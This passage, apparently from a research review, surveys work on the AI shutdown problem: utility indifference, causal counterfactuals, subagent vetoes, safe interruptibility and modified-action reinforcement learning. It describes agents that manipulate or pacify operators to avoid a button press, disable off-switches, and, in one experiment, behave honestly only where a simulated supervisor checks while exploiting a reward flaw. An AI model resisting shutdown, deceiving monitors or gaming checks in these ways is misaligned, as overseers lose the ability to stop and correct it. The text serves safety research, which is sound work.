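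The formulas support the footnote. One can apply Armstrong's update rule to the machinery table by replacing "without a press" with "if the wire blocks the signal" and "after a press" with "if the signal gets through". Every number stays the same, and the agent still chooses the machines that ignore the button.

The remark would be correct about managing the news. If the agent builds the arm but a random event on the wire decides whether the signal arrives, worlds with tails and a blocked signal still count, with a value of 0, so the arm is worth 5, no more than watching. The remark may have been attached to the wrong failure. According to *Forum Digest*, Fallenstein argued in a later post that Armstrong's approach avoids the exact problem in the corrigibility paper but still shifts the agent's probabilities and makes it do stupid things. The post's title refers to "infinite improbability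 drives", a name for the lottery trick.

Another forum post, *Learning values versus indifference*, describes a wider trade-off. An indifferent agent accepts changes to its values but is also indifferent to the process by which it learns them. An agent that is uncertain about its values has a reason both to protect that process and to manipulate it.

### Five flaws to check later versions against

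| Flaw | What a later version should achieve |
|---|---|
| Managing the news | The agent gains nothing by building the arm |
| Failure to preserve shutdown | The agent accepts a small loss so that its machines obey the button |
| Bad bets | The agent refuses bad odds against a press that it expects |
| Manipulation of the human | The agent neither deceives the people who decide nor leaves them uninformed |
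| Undefined "shut down" | The designers can say what the agent should do after a press |

The button version leads to bad bets, as the wire does, because both corrections compensate the agent for whatever it loses if it is shut down. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that the problem extends beyond this particular formula. It shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition for sensible betting between actions that make the event equally likely. If these are the right conditions, a later version can remove the bad bets only by giving up some of the indifference.

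Manipulation is harder to test for, because the 2015 model contains no human beliefs or interests. Its theorem covers only actions that sacrifice some U_N to change the chance of a press, and Soares and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation need not take this form. An indifferent agent has no reason to avoid deceiving its programmers if the deception helps its work or doesn't affect it. The agent also has no reason to volunteer information. It would not take even a second to warn its programmers of a dangerous fault if the only effect were to make a press more likely. Carey and Everitt therefore object that an indifferent agent need not make sure it receives the correct instruction, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a similar complaint about honesty.

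The last flaw is that the paper takes U_S as given. The theorem about obedience guarantees only that the agent will maximise U_S after a press, so any mistake in U_S becomes a mistake in the shutdown. A program on a single computer that has barely affected the outside world could save itself to disk and turn off the power. A safe shutdown is harder to specify for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If it lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

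## 2016 and 2017: indifference is given a causal form before influence diagrams

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop their agent from managing the news, and Soares tried the idea in an online comment on the paper. A reader later quoted his formula in the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024). It compensates the agent with expectations under an intervention:

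U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)], if there is no press

U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)], if there is a press

In the coin example, let U_S be 0. An agent that only watches the coin still expects 5. An agent that builds the arm gets 10 after heads. After tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets E[U_N | do(no press)], which is 5 if the agent computes it before the coin lands. Building the arm therefore gives an expected utility of 7.5, compared with 10 under conditioning. The intervention weakens the incentive to manage the news but leaves some of it, because the agent can still replace a bad result with an average one.

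The formula works better for the construction machinery. It counts both U_N and U_S whether or not anyone presses the button, so the machines score 100 − 1,000 = −900 if they ignore the button and 99 if they obey it.

### Taylor's three-sided die

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, proposed a version that removes the rest of the incentive. It is the first full statement of causal indifference, in which the agent evaluates its policy as if something outside the model set the button, whatever the agent did beforehand. Taylor imagines a die, X, with three sides:

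| Roll | Probability | Effect on the button | What counts towards the agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ε | A hidden mechanism holds it up, however hard anyone pushes | U_N, with weight *q* |
| b | ε | A hidden mechanism presses it | U_S, with weight 1 − *q* |
| ∅ | 1 − 2ε | It works normally | Nothing |

As a formula, where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise:

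U = *q* · [X=a] · U_N + (1 − *q*) · [X=b] · U_S

The agent can see the button but not the die. If it sees that the button is down, the die cannot have landed on a, so U_N no longer counts. The agent's actions can then affect its utility only if the die landed on b, so it maximises U_S. If the button stays up, the same reasoning leads it to maximise U_N. The die has to stay hidden because an agent that saw ∅ would know that its actions could not change its utility, and it would have no reason to obey.

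Before the press, the agent maximises

ε · ( *q* · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − *q*) · E[U_S | do(press)] )

The interventions appear because the die, like Cheryl's coin, is independent of everything else. The factor ε multiplies everything, so it does not affect any choice, and designers can make it small enough that the button almost always works normally.

Taylor's die closely resembles the random event on Armstrong's wire. Taylor mainly adds a roll that forces a press, which gives shutdown its own weight. As Taylor notes, a *q* very close to 1 yields a variant of utility indifference. Designers could instead set the two weights to the real probabilities of no press and a press. Those probabilities depend on what the agent does, which in turn depends on the weights, so the designers would have to find weights that equal the probabilities they lead to.

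A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* later proposed the same weighted sum under the name "causal utility mixing". The commenter thought that no utility function could represent this rule, which would leave open whether an agent would keep the rule when rewriting itself. Taylor's die removes part of this worry, because her agent maximises the expectation of a single fixed utility function defined over worlds that include the die roll.

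### The arm and the machines under the new formula

If the die lands on a, the button stays up even when the arm pushes it after tails. The world with tails still counts, with a value of 0, so E[U_N | do(no press)] is 5 whether the agent builds the arm or only watches. The agent will therefore not build the arm if doing so has any downside. It also gains nothing by removing an arm that presses the button on heads. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 is worth 0.001 with or without an arm, so the agent keeps doing its steady work.

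The preservation failure goes away for a different reason. Suppose an action gains 1 in normal operation and loses 100 if there is a shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved that their agent would take it. With equal weights, Taylor's agent values it at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5 and refuses. But the refusal depends on *q*:

| Weight *q* on normal operation | Value of the action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
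| 0.5 | −49.5 | Refuse |
| 0.9 | −9.1 | Refuse |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | Refuse |
| 0.999 | +0.899 | Accept |

In general, the agent refuses a gain *g* that causes a shutdown loss *d* if *q* is less than *d* / (*g* + *d*). This result doesn't depend on the intervention, since Arbital's weighted formula gives the same result while conditioning on the button. Taylor's formula uses fixed weights to deal with the machines and an intervention to deal with the arm.

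Choosing *q* is harder than it looks in the table, because the units of U_S are arbitrary. If the designers write the loss as 10 instead of 100, an agent with *q* = 0.99 accepts the action, although nothing about the shutdown has changed. The designers have to decide how much normal work to give up for a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues had asked the same question without answering it, and Taylor's formula lets the designers put in their own answer.

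If *q* is below 1, the agent also no longer behaves like a pure U_N-maximiser before the press. Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed. Suppose committing to a plan at once is worth 100 for U_N and 0 for U_S, while waiting is worth 90 and 60. With equal weights, committing scores 50 and waiting scores 75, so the agent waits. It waits even if the real chance of a press is one in a million, because the designers set *q* without regard to that chance.

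One benefit of the extra caution is that it gives the AI a reason to make sure it can receive the stop signal. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post that independently reinvents Taylor's method, describes a stop button that will not work until the AI repairs a circuit breaker. An AI that treats the button as certainly unpressed sees no value in the repair, but one that treats the button's position as a fixed fact, with a 50% chance of being down, has a reason to find out which it is. If continuing is worth 10 when the button is up, stopping is worth 10 when it is down, and a mistake is worth 0, the AI can expect 5 without the repair and 10 with it, so it will give up as much as 5 to make the repair. This partly answers Carey and Everitt's complaint that indifferent agents need not make sure they receive instructions.

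The agent does not protect the button in other ways. According to the post, it would ignore a hand moving towards the button and switch off only once the button went down. It would make no serious effort to press the button itself, but it would not avoid stepping on a button left on the floor.

### Bad bets and human resistance

Taylor concluded that the method "ultimately fails" for two reasons. First, the agent makes bad bets. In the cases that count, the die decides whether the button goes down, so the agent acts as though people's efforts to press it made no difference. Like Armstrong's agent, it will accept a bet that wins 1 if the button stays up and loses 100 if the button goes down, because the loss occurs only in cases where U_N does not count.

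Soares and colleagues already knew of this flaw in 2015. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* now includes a note in which its author calls the design obsolete for the same reason.

The other problem, which Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, is that people who push the button and see it fail might try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The agent cares about U_N in exactly the worlds where the button cannot go down, and this happens in some of those worlds, so the agent has a reason to manipulate people into not resisting. Taylor thought that telling people in advance not to use bombs was a brittle and unrealistic solution.

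Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will try to press the button, that undisturbed work is worth 100, and that bombing reduces this to 20. The agent can pacify everyone beforehand, which lowers the value of the outcome by 5.

| How the agent calculates U_N | Leave people alone | Pacify them |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on no press | 100 | 95 |
| Under do(no press) | 84 | 95 |

If the button works whenever someone pushes it, an unpressed button means that nobody tried, so an agent that conditions on the button being unpressed does not need to guard against bombs. The intervention breaks that link, so the agent has to consider people who want it to stop and find that the button does not work. *Corrigibility* does not mention this problem, and its method gives the better answer in this example. Armstrong's wire has the same problem, which Taylor reintroduced by returning to a random event.

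Taylor traced both problems to the agent's neglect of the ∅ cases, which make up nearly all of the real probability. She thought a form of indifference without causal counterfactuals would be better, but was unsure whether one existed.

*An Impossibility Proof* gives a partly negative answer. Its example is about bets on a war, and a commenter restated it in terms of shutdown. In that version, the agent can act in an alarming or a reassuring way, and it can bet that it will or won't be shut down.

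| Behaviour and bet | Value if not shut down | Value if shut down | Chance of shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, bets against shutdown | 1.0 | 0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Alarming, bets on shutdown | −0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Reassuring, bets on shutdown | 0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, bets against shutdown | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |

To bet sensibly, an agent should bet on shutdown if its behaviour is alarming and against shutdown if its behaviour is reassuring. To be indifferent, it should prefer an option that is better both with and without a shutdown. When it bets on shutdown, it should therefore prefer reassuring behaviour, because 0 is more than −0.1 and 1.0 is more than 0.9. When it bets against shutdown, it should prefer alarming behaviour for the same reason. These four preferences form a circle. An agent that gives the two cases equal weight avoids the circle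 by betting badly. It values the two bets that are really worth 0.8 at only 0.4, and rejects them for options it values at 0.5.

The commenter doubts that designers should want sensible betting in this sense. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. Either way, the chance of a press is close to zero. The virus works sooner, so the betting condition requires the AI to choose it. The example counts against the condition, but an intervention on the button would not rule out the virus either, because the virus also scores higher under do(no press). The AI would reject the virus only if U_S penalised it heavily enough.

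### Armstrong's default action

Armstrong's 2017 post *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* addressed the problem of failed attempts. In it, an AI will maximise either *u* or *v*, depending on what people choose. Armstrong weights each function by the probability that people would have chosen it if the AI had taken some default action. The AI then gains nothing by changing their choice, and the method doesn't involve a failed button.

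In his example, people are equally likely to choose either function, and the AI has a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, the AI can spend the money to raise the chosen function to 1. Without the winnings, *u* is worth 0 and *v* is worth 0.5. Under the default action, the AI expects 0.1 from *u* and 0.55 from *v*, an average of 0.325. It could instead force people to choose *u* exactly when the ticket wins. When people would have chosen *v*, the winnings would then go to *u* and *v* would stay at 0.5. This lowers the average to 0.3, so the AI has no reason to force the choice.

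Armstrong had written that causal counterfactuals allow the lottery trick. Taylor replied in the comments that only the evidential version does, and he removed the remark. She also worked out that an AI designed to disregard its influence on people's decisions would sometimes ignore a real shutdown signal. For example, patient operators would never shut down an AI that did nothing, so an AI that learned its operators were patient would carry on even if its later behaviour led them to press the button. Armstrong agreed with this reading.

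### Events that an agent cannot rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke put these ideas into a common framework later that year. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half of the attendees are old enough to drink, and two-thirds of people look like they belong to their actual age group. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one or ask for identification, and it loses 1 for asking. In 1% of cases, a human then checks the person's age, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot by 1 for the mistake. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

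With only the wristband reward, the robot would give wristbands to people who look old enough, and with only the drinks reward, it would serve the people wearing them. With both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. Honest sorting earns half a drink per person minus a 1-in-300 chance of a penalty, which is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300. Giving everyone a wristband earns 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

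The robot can do this because it controls who has a wristband. An unriggable event X, by contrast, has the same expected probability under any two policies π and π′, after any history *h*:

I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

An agent can rig whether a person has a wristband, or the state of a button within its reach, but it can't rig the person's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two ways to replace a riggable event with an unriggable one.

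Their policy counterfactual asks whether the event would have happened if the agent had always followed a default policy π₀. The agent works out how likely each starting state *s* is, given what it has seen, and how likely the event would be from there:

I_Y(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀)

The robot's default policy is to ask everyone for identification. Following it would be terrible, with an expected reward of −1, but only adults would get wristbands, so Y effectively means being old enough. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults. As in Armstrong's forum post, the agent responds to what would have happened and can ignore what people actually do. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is useless if humans are meant to have real control through X.

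The causal counterfactual is meant to provide that control. It uses two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀, and the reward I_{Y₀}R₀ + I_{Y₁}R₁. Whatever the agent does, Y₁ must be no more probable than X, and Y₀ no more probable than X not happening. Each event must be independent of its own reward, and the agent must never be able to rule out both. Once X is certain, Y₀ is impossible and the agent maximises R₁, and once X is certain not to happen, the agent maximises R₀.

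For the robot, the two events are that a human checked someone and found valid identification, and that a human checked someone and found none. Serving a drink counts for +1 in one case, −1 in the other and 0 if no human made a check. Working through the probabilities gives these expected rewards:

| Reward for drinks depends on | Honest sorting | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The wristband | 149/300 | 297/300 |
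| Policy counterfactual | 50/300 | 49/300 |
| Causal counterfactual | 1/600 | 0 |

The rare human check has the same role as Taylor's die. Anyone a human checks ends up with the right wristband, so the robot earns nothing extra at the bar by handing out more wristbands. Likewise, a roll of b guarantees a press and a roll of a prevents one, whatever Taylor's agent does. Armstrong and O'Rourke also prove that an agent whose reward is constant whenever some unriggable event occurs behaves as if that event were impossible. Taylor's agent gets nothing after ∅, so it acts as if the die could not land on ∅, which explains its strange bets.

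Koen Holtman, who later published designs of his own, considers the 2015 attempt a failure and, in a comment, calls the 2017 one "a correct design". The design is correct under its stated conditions, but the independence condition excludes one of the hardest cases. If people react to a jammed button with bombs, U_N depends on whether the die landed on a, and the theorem does not apply. This problem does not arise in the concert, because nobody there resists the human checks.

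Armstrong and O'Rourke also keep the older compensation method, for agents that must move smoothly from a reward R to a reward R′. They point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the expected value of R′, which gives the agent a small stake in R′. Applied to the construction machinery with a 1% stake and a 50% chance of a press, machines that ignore the button score 100 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 95, and machines that obey it score 99. The agent now writes the safer software, but it also cares slightly whether anyone presses the button. If a shutdown is worth 20, the 1% stake adds 0.2 to the value of a press, and the agent would sacrifice up to that much reward to cause one.

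### Two subagents with vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell tried to overcome the obstacles MIRI had found by using the same two interventions without adding the expected utilities together. Their AI contains two subagents. One maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(press)], both conditional on what the AI has observed. If the subagents don't agree on an action, the AI takes a default action.

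Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to begin with a bet on whether the button will be pressed. Each agrees to give up all control if it loses, because each acts as if it could not lose. Once the button has been pressed or not, the subagent that was right controls the AI, so the AI obeys the button. Before then, the AI can't take any action that is worse than the default for either subagent. If doing nothing is worth 0 to both, the shutdown subagent vetoes machines that ignore the button, because they are worth −1,000 to it. No choice of weights can override this veto, whereas Taylor's agent accepts the machines if *q* is high enough.

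If the subagents can randomise between plans, any efficient bargain still maximises some weighted sum of their values, so the bargaining sets the weights that Taylor left to the designers. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the subagent for normal work. A commenter objected that a subagent with a veto can always threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share. Another difficulty is that if the default action is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may be content with it and veto every alternative.

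They were least confident that the AI would leave the button alone. One commenter tried to construct a counterexample from three equally likely scenarios:

| Scenario | U_N | U_S |
|---|---|---|
| The button is pressed | 0 | 0 |
| The button is not pressed | 0 | 0 |
| The AI controls the button | 6 | −6 |

If the AI leaves the button unpressed in the last scenario, the average U_N without a press rises from 0 to 3, and the average U_S with a press rises from −3 to 0, so both subagents would agree to manipulate the button. Wentworth replied that this calculation uses ordinary conditioning. Under do(), neither subagent believes it can control the button, even in the last scenario, so neither gains from the plan. The commenter accepted the correction. Another commenter worried that the AI would copy itself without the part that receives the signal. Wentworth answered that each subagent expects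 the button to be in its favour, so both want an accurate reading of it.

Everitt commented that the proposal looked closely related to Taylor's, and it has the same problem with bad bets. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would bet heavily that the button is independent of the person pressing it. Wentworth's first idea for a fix was to add a third subagent with ordinary beliefs that would trade with the other two, but he did not know whether this would give the AI a reason to influence the button. Human resistance also remains a problem, unless the shutdown subagent happens to object to the manipulation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI would not particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

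With more time steps, the design needs a subagent for every moment when someone might first press the button. This can make the AI short-sighted. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and returns 10 at every later step. A subagent that is certain of a shutdown at the next step expects only the cost, so it may veto the investment. Wentworth replied that this depends on how the shutdown utility function treats the investment, because the subagents may value it differently.

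Participants in the discussion also disagreed about whether Holtman had solved MIRI's version of the problem in 2019, and they did not resolve the question. Wentworth argued that Holtman's agent acts as a pure U_N-maximiser before the button is pressed and would therefore build successors that ignore the button. A defender pointed to Holtman's simulation, in which the agent could build such successors but does not.

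*Stop button towards a causal solution* discusses a proposal to intervene on people's wish to stop the AI instead of on the button. This avoids the case in which people push a button that will not move, but it also creates a new way for the AI to disregard people. In one critic's example, the AI locks the doors to its button and explains that people want to press it for ordinary reasons, while it cares only about wishes that come from an intervention.

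More recently, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning those in which shutdown comes at the same time. This method needs no hidden die or intervention. Thornley proves that, together with other conditions, such preferences make an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. The agent would not give up even 1 unit to reduce the chance of an early shutdown from 90% to 10%, because doing so would leave it worse off at every length. Thornley argues that the agent would still be useful. But an agent that ignores the probability of shutdown when it plans will also ignore that probability when it is offered a bet on being shut down.

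## 2016 to 2021: safe interruptibility and its causal re-analysis

Utility indifference concerns an agent that knows what its button does and plans accordingly. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, and they may come to avoid interruptions without planning to, because the situations that lead to them have earned little reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to prevent this.

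Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it is raining, so a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, and it gets no reward. Carrying boxes then yields about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

This problem is narrower than MIRI's. As Arbital points out, the agents cannot reflect on themselves or change their own code, so researchers need not ask whether they would keep their shutdown behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, whereas Soares and colleagues allowed for mistakes in U_N. The meaning of "interruptibility" has since broadened. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that operators can pause, redirect,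 stop or reverse an agent and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls.

### Interruptions that replace the agent's policy

Orseau and Armstrong leave the agent's rewards and observations alone and temporarily replace its policy. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(h), a number from 0 to 1, gives the degree to which the history *h* calls for an interruption, for example because somebody has pressed a button or the robot is at the edge of a cliff.
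- θ_t limits the probability that the interruption then takes effect at time *t*.
- π^INT is the policy the agent follows while interrupted, such as standing still.

If the agent's own policy is π, it actually acts according to

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t · I(h) · π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t · I(h)) · π(a | h)

θ_t is a parameter of the agent that sets the chance that a button press works. It is unrelated to how often people press the button. This resembles Armstrong's wire, but here the purpose of the failures is to let the agent explore. If people always interrupted the agent in some situation, it would never find out what its other actions would do there. Orseau and Armstrong require θ_t to rise to 1, so that failures become ever rarer.

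The definition of safe interruptibility compares two policies from wherever the interrupted agent has ended up. One is the best possible policy if no more interruptions occur, and the other is the agent's own policy, also without interruptions. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π^INT, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which

V(best policy, no interruptions) − V(agent's policy, no interruptions) → 0

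In the strong version the gap shrinks to zero, and in the weak version the gap's average over time shrinks to zero. Both policies start from the interrupted agent's history because that agent may have made mistakes it cannot undo.

In Pearl's notation, which Orseau and Armstrong do not use, the definition concerns how the agent behaves under do(no interruption), much as causal indifference uses an intervention on the button.

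### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard learning algorithms that keep a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate a little towards a target made up of the reward *r* just received and the discounted value of the next state *s′*. The algorithms differ in how they value that state:

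Q-learning: r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, the action actually taken next)

Safe-Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, an action drawn from the agent's own policy)

Orseau and Armstrong modified the Sarsa algorithm to make it safely interruptible. When an interruption forces an action on the agent, their version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its value estimates using the action that the agent's own policy would have produced.

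Their proof that Sarsa fails uses a world with two states. In state 1, action *a* earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, action *a* earns 1 and action *b* earns 0, and an interruption forces the agent to take *b*. Let γ be 0.5, and let both actions in state 2 lead back to state 1. Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 2, so the estimates in state 2 are 2 for *a* and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for *b*.

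Now suppose the agent takes *a* in state 1 and an interruption follows in state 2. The Q-learning target for *a* in state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as before. The Sarsa target uses the forced action and is only 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is below the 1.9 it expects from *b*, so it switches to *b*. When interruptions in state 2 are almost certain, the estimates settle as follows:

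| Algorithm | Value of *a* in state 1 | Value of *b* in state 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | *a* |
| Sarsa | 1.45 | 1.8 | *b* |
| Safe-Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | *a* |

The Sarsa agent no longer enters state 2, so nobody interrupts it. With interruptions switched off, its policy would earn 1.8 out of a possible 2. This gap never closes, so Sarsa is not even weakly safe. Q-learning also learns that the forced action yields low reward, but it still values state 2 by the best action available there.

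The theorems for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite world in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, even as its random exploration fades. One schedule that allows this is θ_t = 1 − c′/log t, with c′ between 0 and 1. If c′ is 1, a press still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer but slows exploration, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ_t could rise faster. The guarantees also apply only in the limit, so they do not bound how much interruptions may distort behaviour along the way. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents that learn together, where interruptions can change the joint policy they learn.

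Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no computer could run. This agent can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. It goes through a list of possible worlds, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience, and sometimes explores at random. In its original form it explored so rarely that θ_t could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), which would mean a failure rate of about 38% after a million steps. They make it explore more often, which reduces the rate to 7%, the same as under the other schedule.

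They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The counterexample works because interruptions are treated as changes to the agent's behavior rather than as part of the world it models, so the agent doesn't account for them when it plans. It would take a separate argument to show that an agent that modeled its own interruptions wouldn't resist shutdown.

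An agent that ignores interruptions can also earn less. If an interruption in state 2 is certain, an agent that keeps choosing *a* actually earns only 1.33, compared with 1.8 for one that chooses *b*. This is the bad-bets flaw again, and it is built into safe interruptibility, which by definition requires the agent to behave as if nobody will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong recognise the problem for a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. The robot should leave its work in good order beforehand, but an agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to do so. They suggest scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

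### A compensatory reward of zero

Safe interruptibility looks unlike utility indifference, because nobody adjusts the agent's utility. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed in 2017 that the two fit the same formula. When an agent's policy changes from π to π′, the reward that would make up for the change is

C = W(π) − W(π′)

where W is the agent's own estimate of the value of continuing. Q-learning is an off-policy algorithm, which means that it learns about the best policy whatever policy it is following. Its W is therefore the same for π and π′, and the compensatory reward is zero. For Sarsa, which learns on-policy, the compensation is

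C = αγ · [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, *a* is the action the agent would have taken and *a′* is the action it was forced to take. In the two-state example, C is α × 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5α, which has the same effect as raising the Sarsa target from 1.5 to 2. Safe-Sarsa is therefore Sarsa with the compensation included in its update.

The reward function stays the same, so this case is simpler than using corrective rewards for a change of values. But the compensation still keeps the agent from planning for the consequences of being stopped. Suppose a robot loses 100 units of reward if an interruption makes it drop a fragile load. With Q-learning or Safe-Sarsa, the robot will learn that the forced action loses reward, but it will not learn to put the load down before entering a place where people often interrupt it. Soares and colleagues' agent neglected its construction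 machinery for a similar reason.

### Modified actions and their influence diagrams

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put interruptions into a more general model. A Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

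P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action *a* actually occurs in state *s* if the agent's policy is π. With a fixed θ and interruptions that depend only on the current state, Orseau and Armstrong's formula is one example of P_A. The function can also represent a forbidden action, a robot with a damaged motor or a policy that engineers have compressed to fit on a small chip.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states, so it can describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation, or who examines its neural network's activity before letting it proceed. The 2016 scheme cannot describe these supervisors because its I and π^INT depend only on what has already happened.

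Langlois and Everitt then draw an influence diagram in which P_A is a chance node and the policy is a decision. An arrow runs from P_A to the policy because training can adapt the policy to the modifications. In this diagram, the agent can have a reason to respond to P_A only if two directed paths lead from P_A to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. The place where the paths meet determines what the agent could gain:

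- If they meet before the path through the policy has reached a state, the agent may gain by changing the policy itself, for instance so that it falsely looks interpretable to a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial policy incentive.
- If they meet at a state or later, the agent may gain by steering towards states where modifications matter less, for instance by disabling an off-switch. They call this an adversarial state incentive.

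These incentives concern how a policy responds to modifications, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns whether influencing a variable is a means to utility. Langlois and Everitt sort algorithms by what they optimise:

| What the algorithm optimises | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, treating the policy as a black box | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
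| Value of the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value of the intended next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Value of the executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies test variants of whole policies and favour those that get the most reward. Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa, and Virtual Sarsa uses the same update rule as Safe-Sarsa.

The proof for Q-learning takes two lines. The equation that defines its solution does not contain P_A, so the solution is the best policy for a world where nobody modifies any actions. The algorithm reaches this solution if it keeps trying every action in every state. Modifications can prevent this even if the agent explores randomly, for example by always blocking an action. Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that preserve enough exploration, whereas Langlois and Everitt assume there is enough.

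Empirical Sarsa may have no stable policy. In one example, a supervisor replaces action 3 with a harmful action, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1. As long as the probability is lower, action 3 has the highest estimated value, at least 2.8 compared with 2 for action 1. Once the policy always chooses action 3, the value of action 3 falls to −0.8, so no policy is a best response to the value estimates it produces.

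The classification also shows that Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications just as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy. This corrects an explanation that Jan Leike and colleagues had proposed for earlier experiments. They suspected that off-policy algorithms ignore modifications and on-policy algorithms adapt to them. Safe-Sarsa was already a counterexample in 2016, although nobody had drawn a general rule from it.

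### What the trained agents did

Langlois and Everitt's main experiment tests a supervisor who relies on simulation. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

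They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column follows from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
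| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that always chose the real task and worked honestly would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are the most desirable of the four because they leave the flaw visible to the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa avoided the real task but did not learn to deceive the check, as expected without a policy incentive.

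Two small grid worlds show the drawback of ignoring modifications to an agent's actions. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off-switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which a random move replaces its chosen move 90% of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores its supervisor's interruptions also ignores damage to itself, unless the designers represent the damage as a change in the world rather than in the agent's action.

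These results are less reliable than those of the main experiment. The main text reports 15 runs and 100 million steps, while the appendix reports 10 runs of 10 million steps. Some Virtual Sarsa runs also fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

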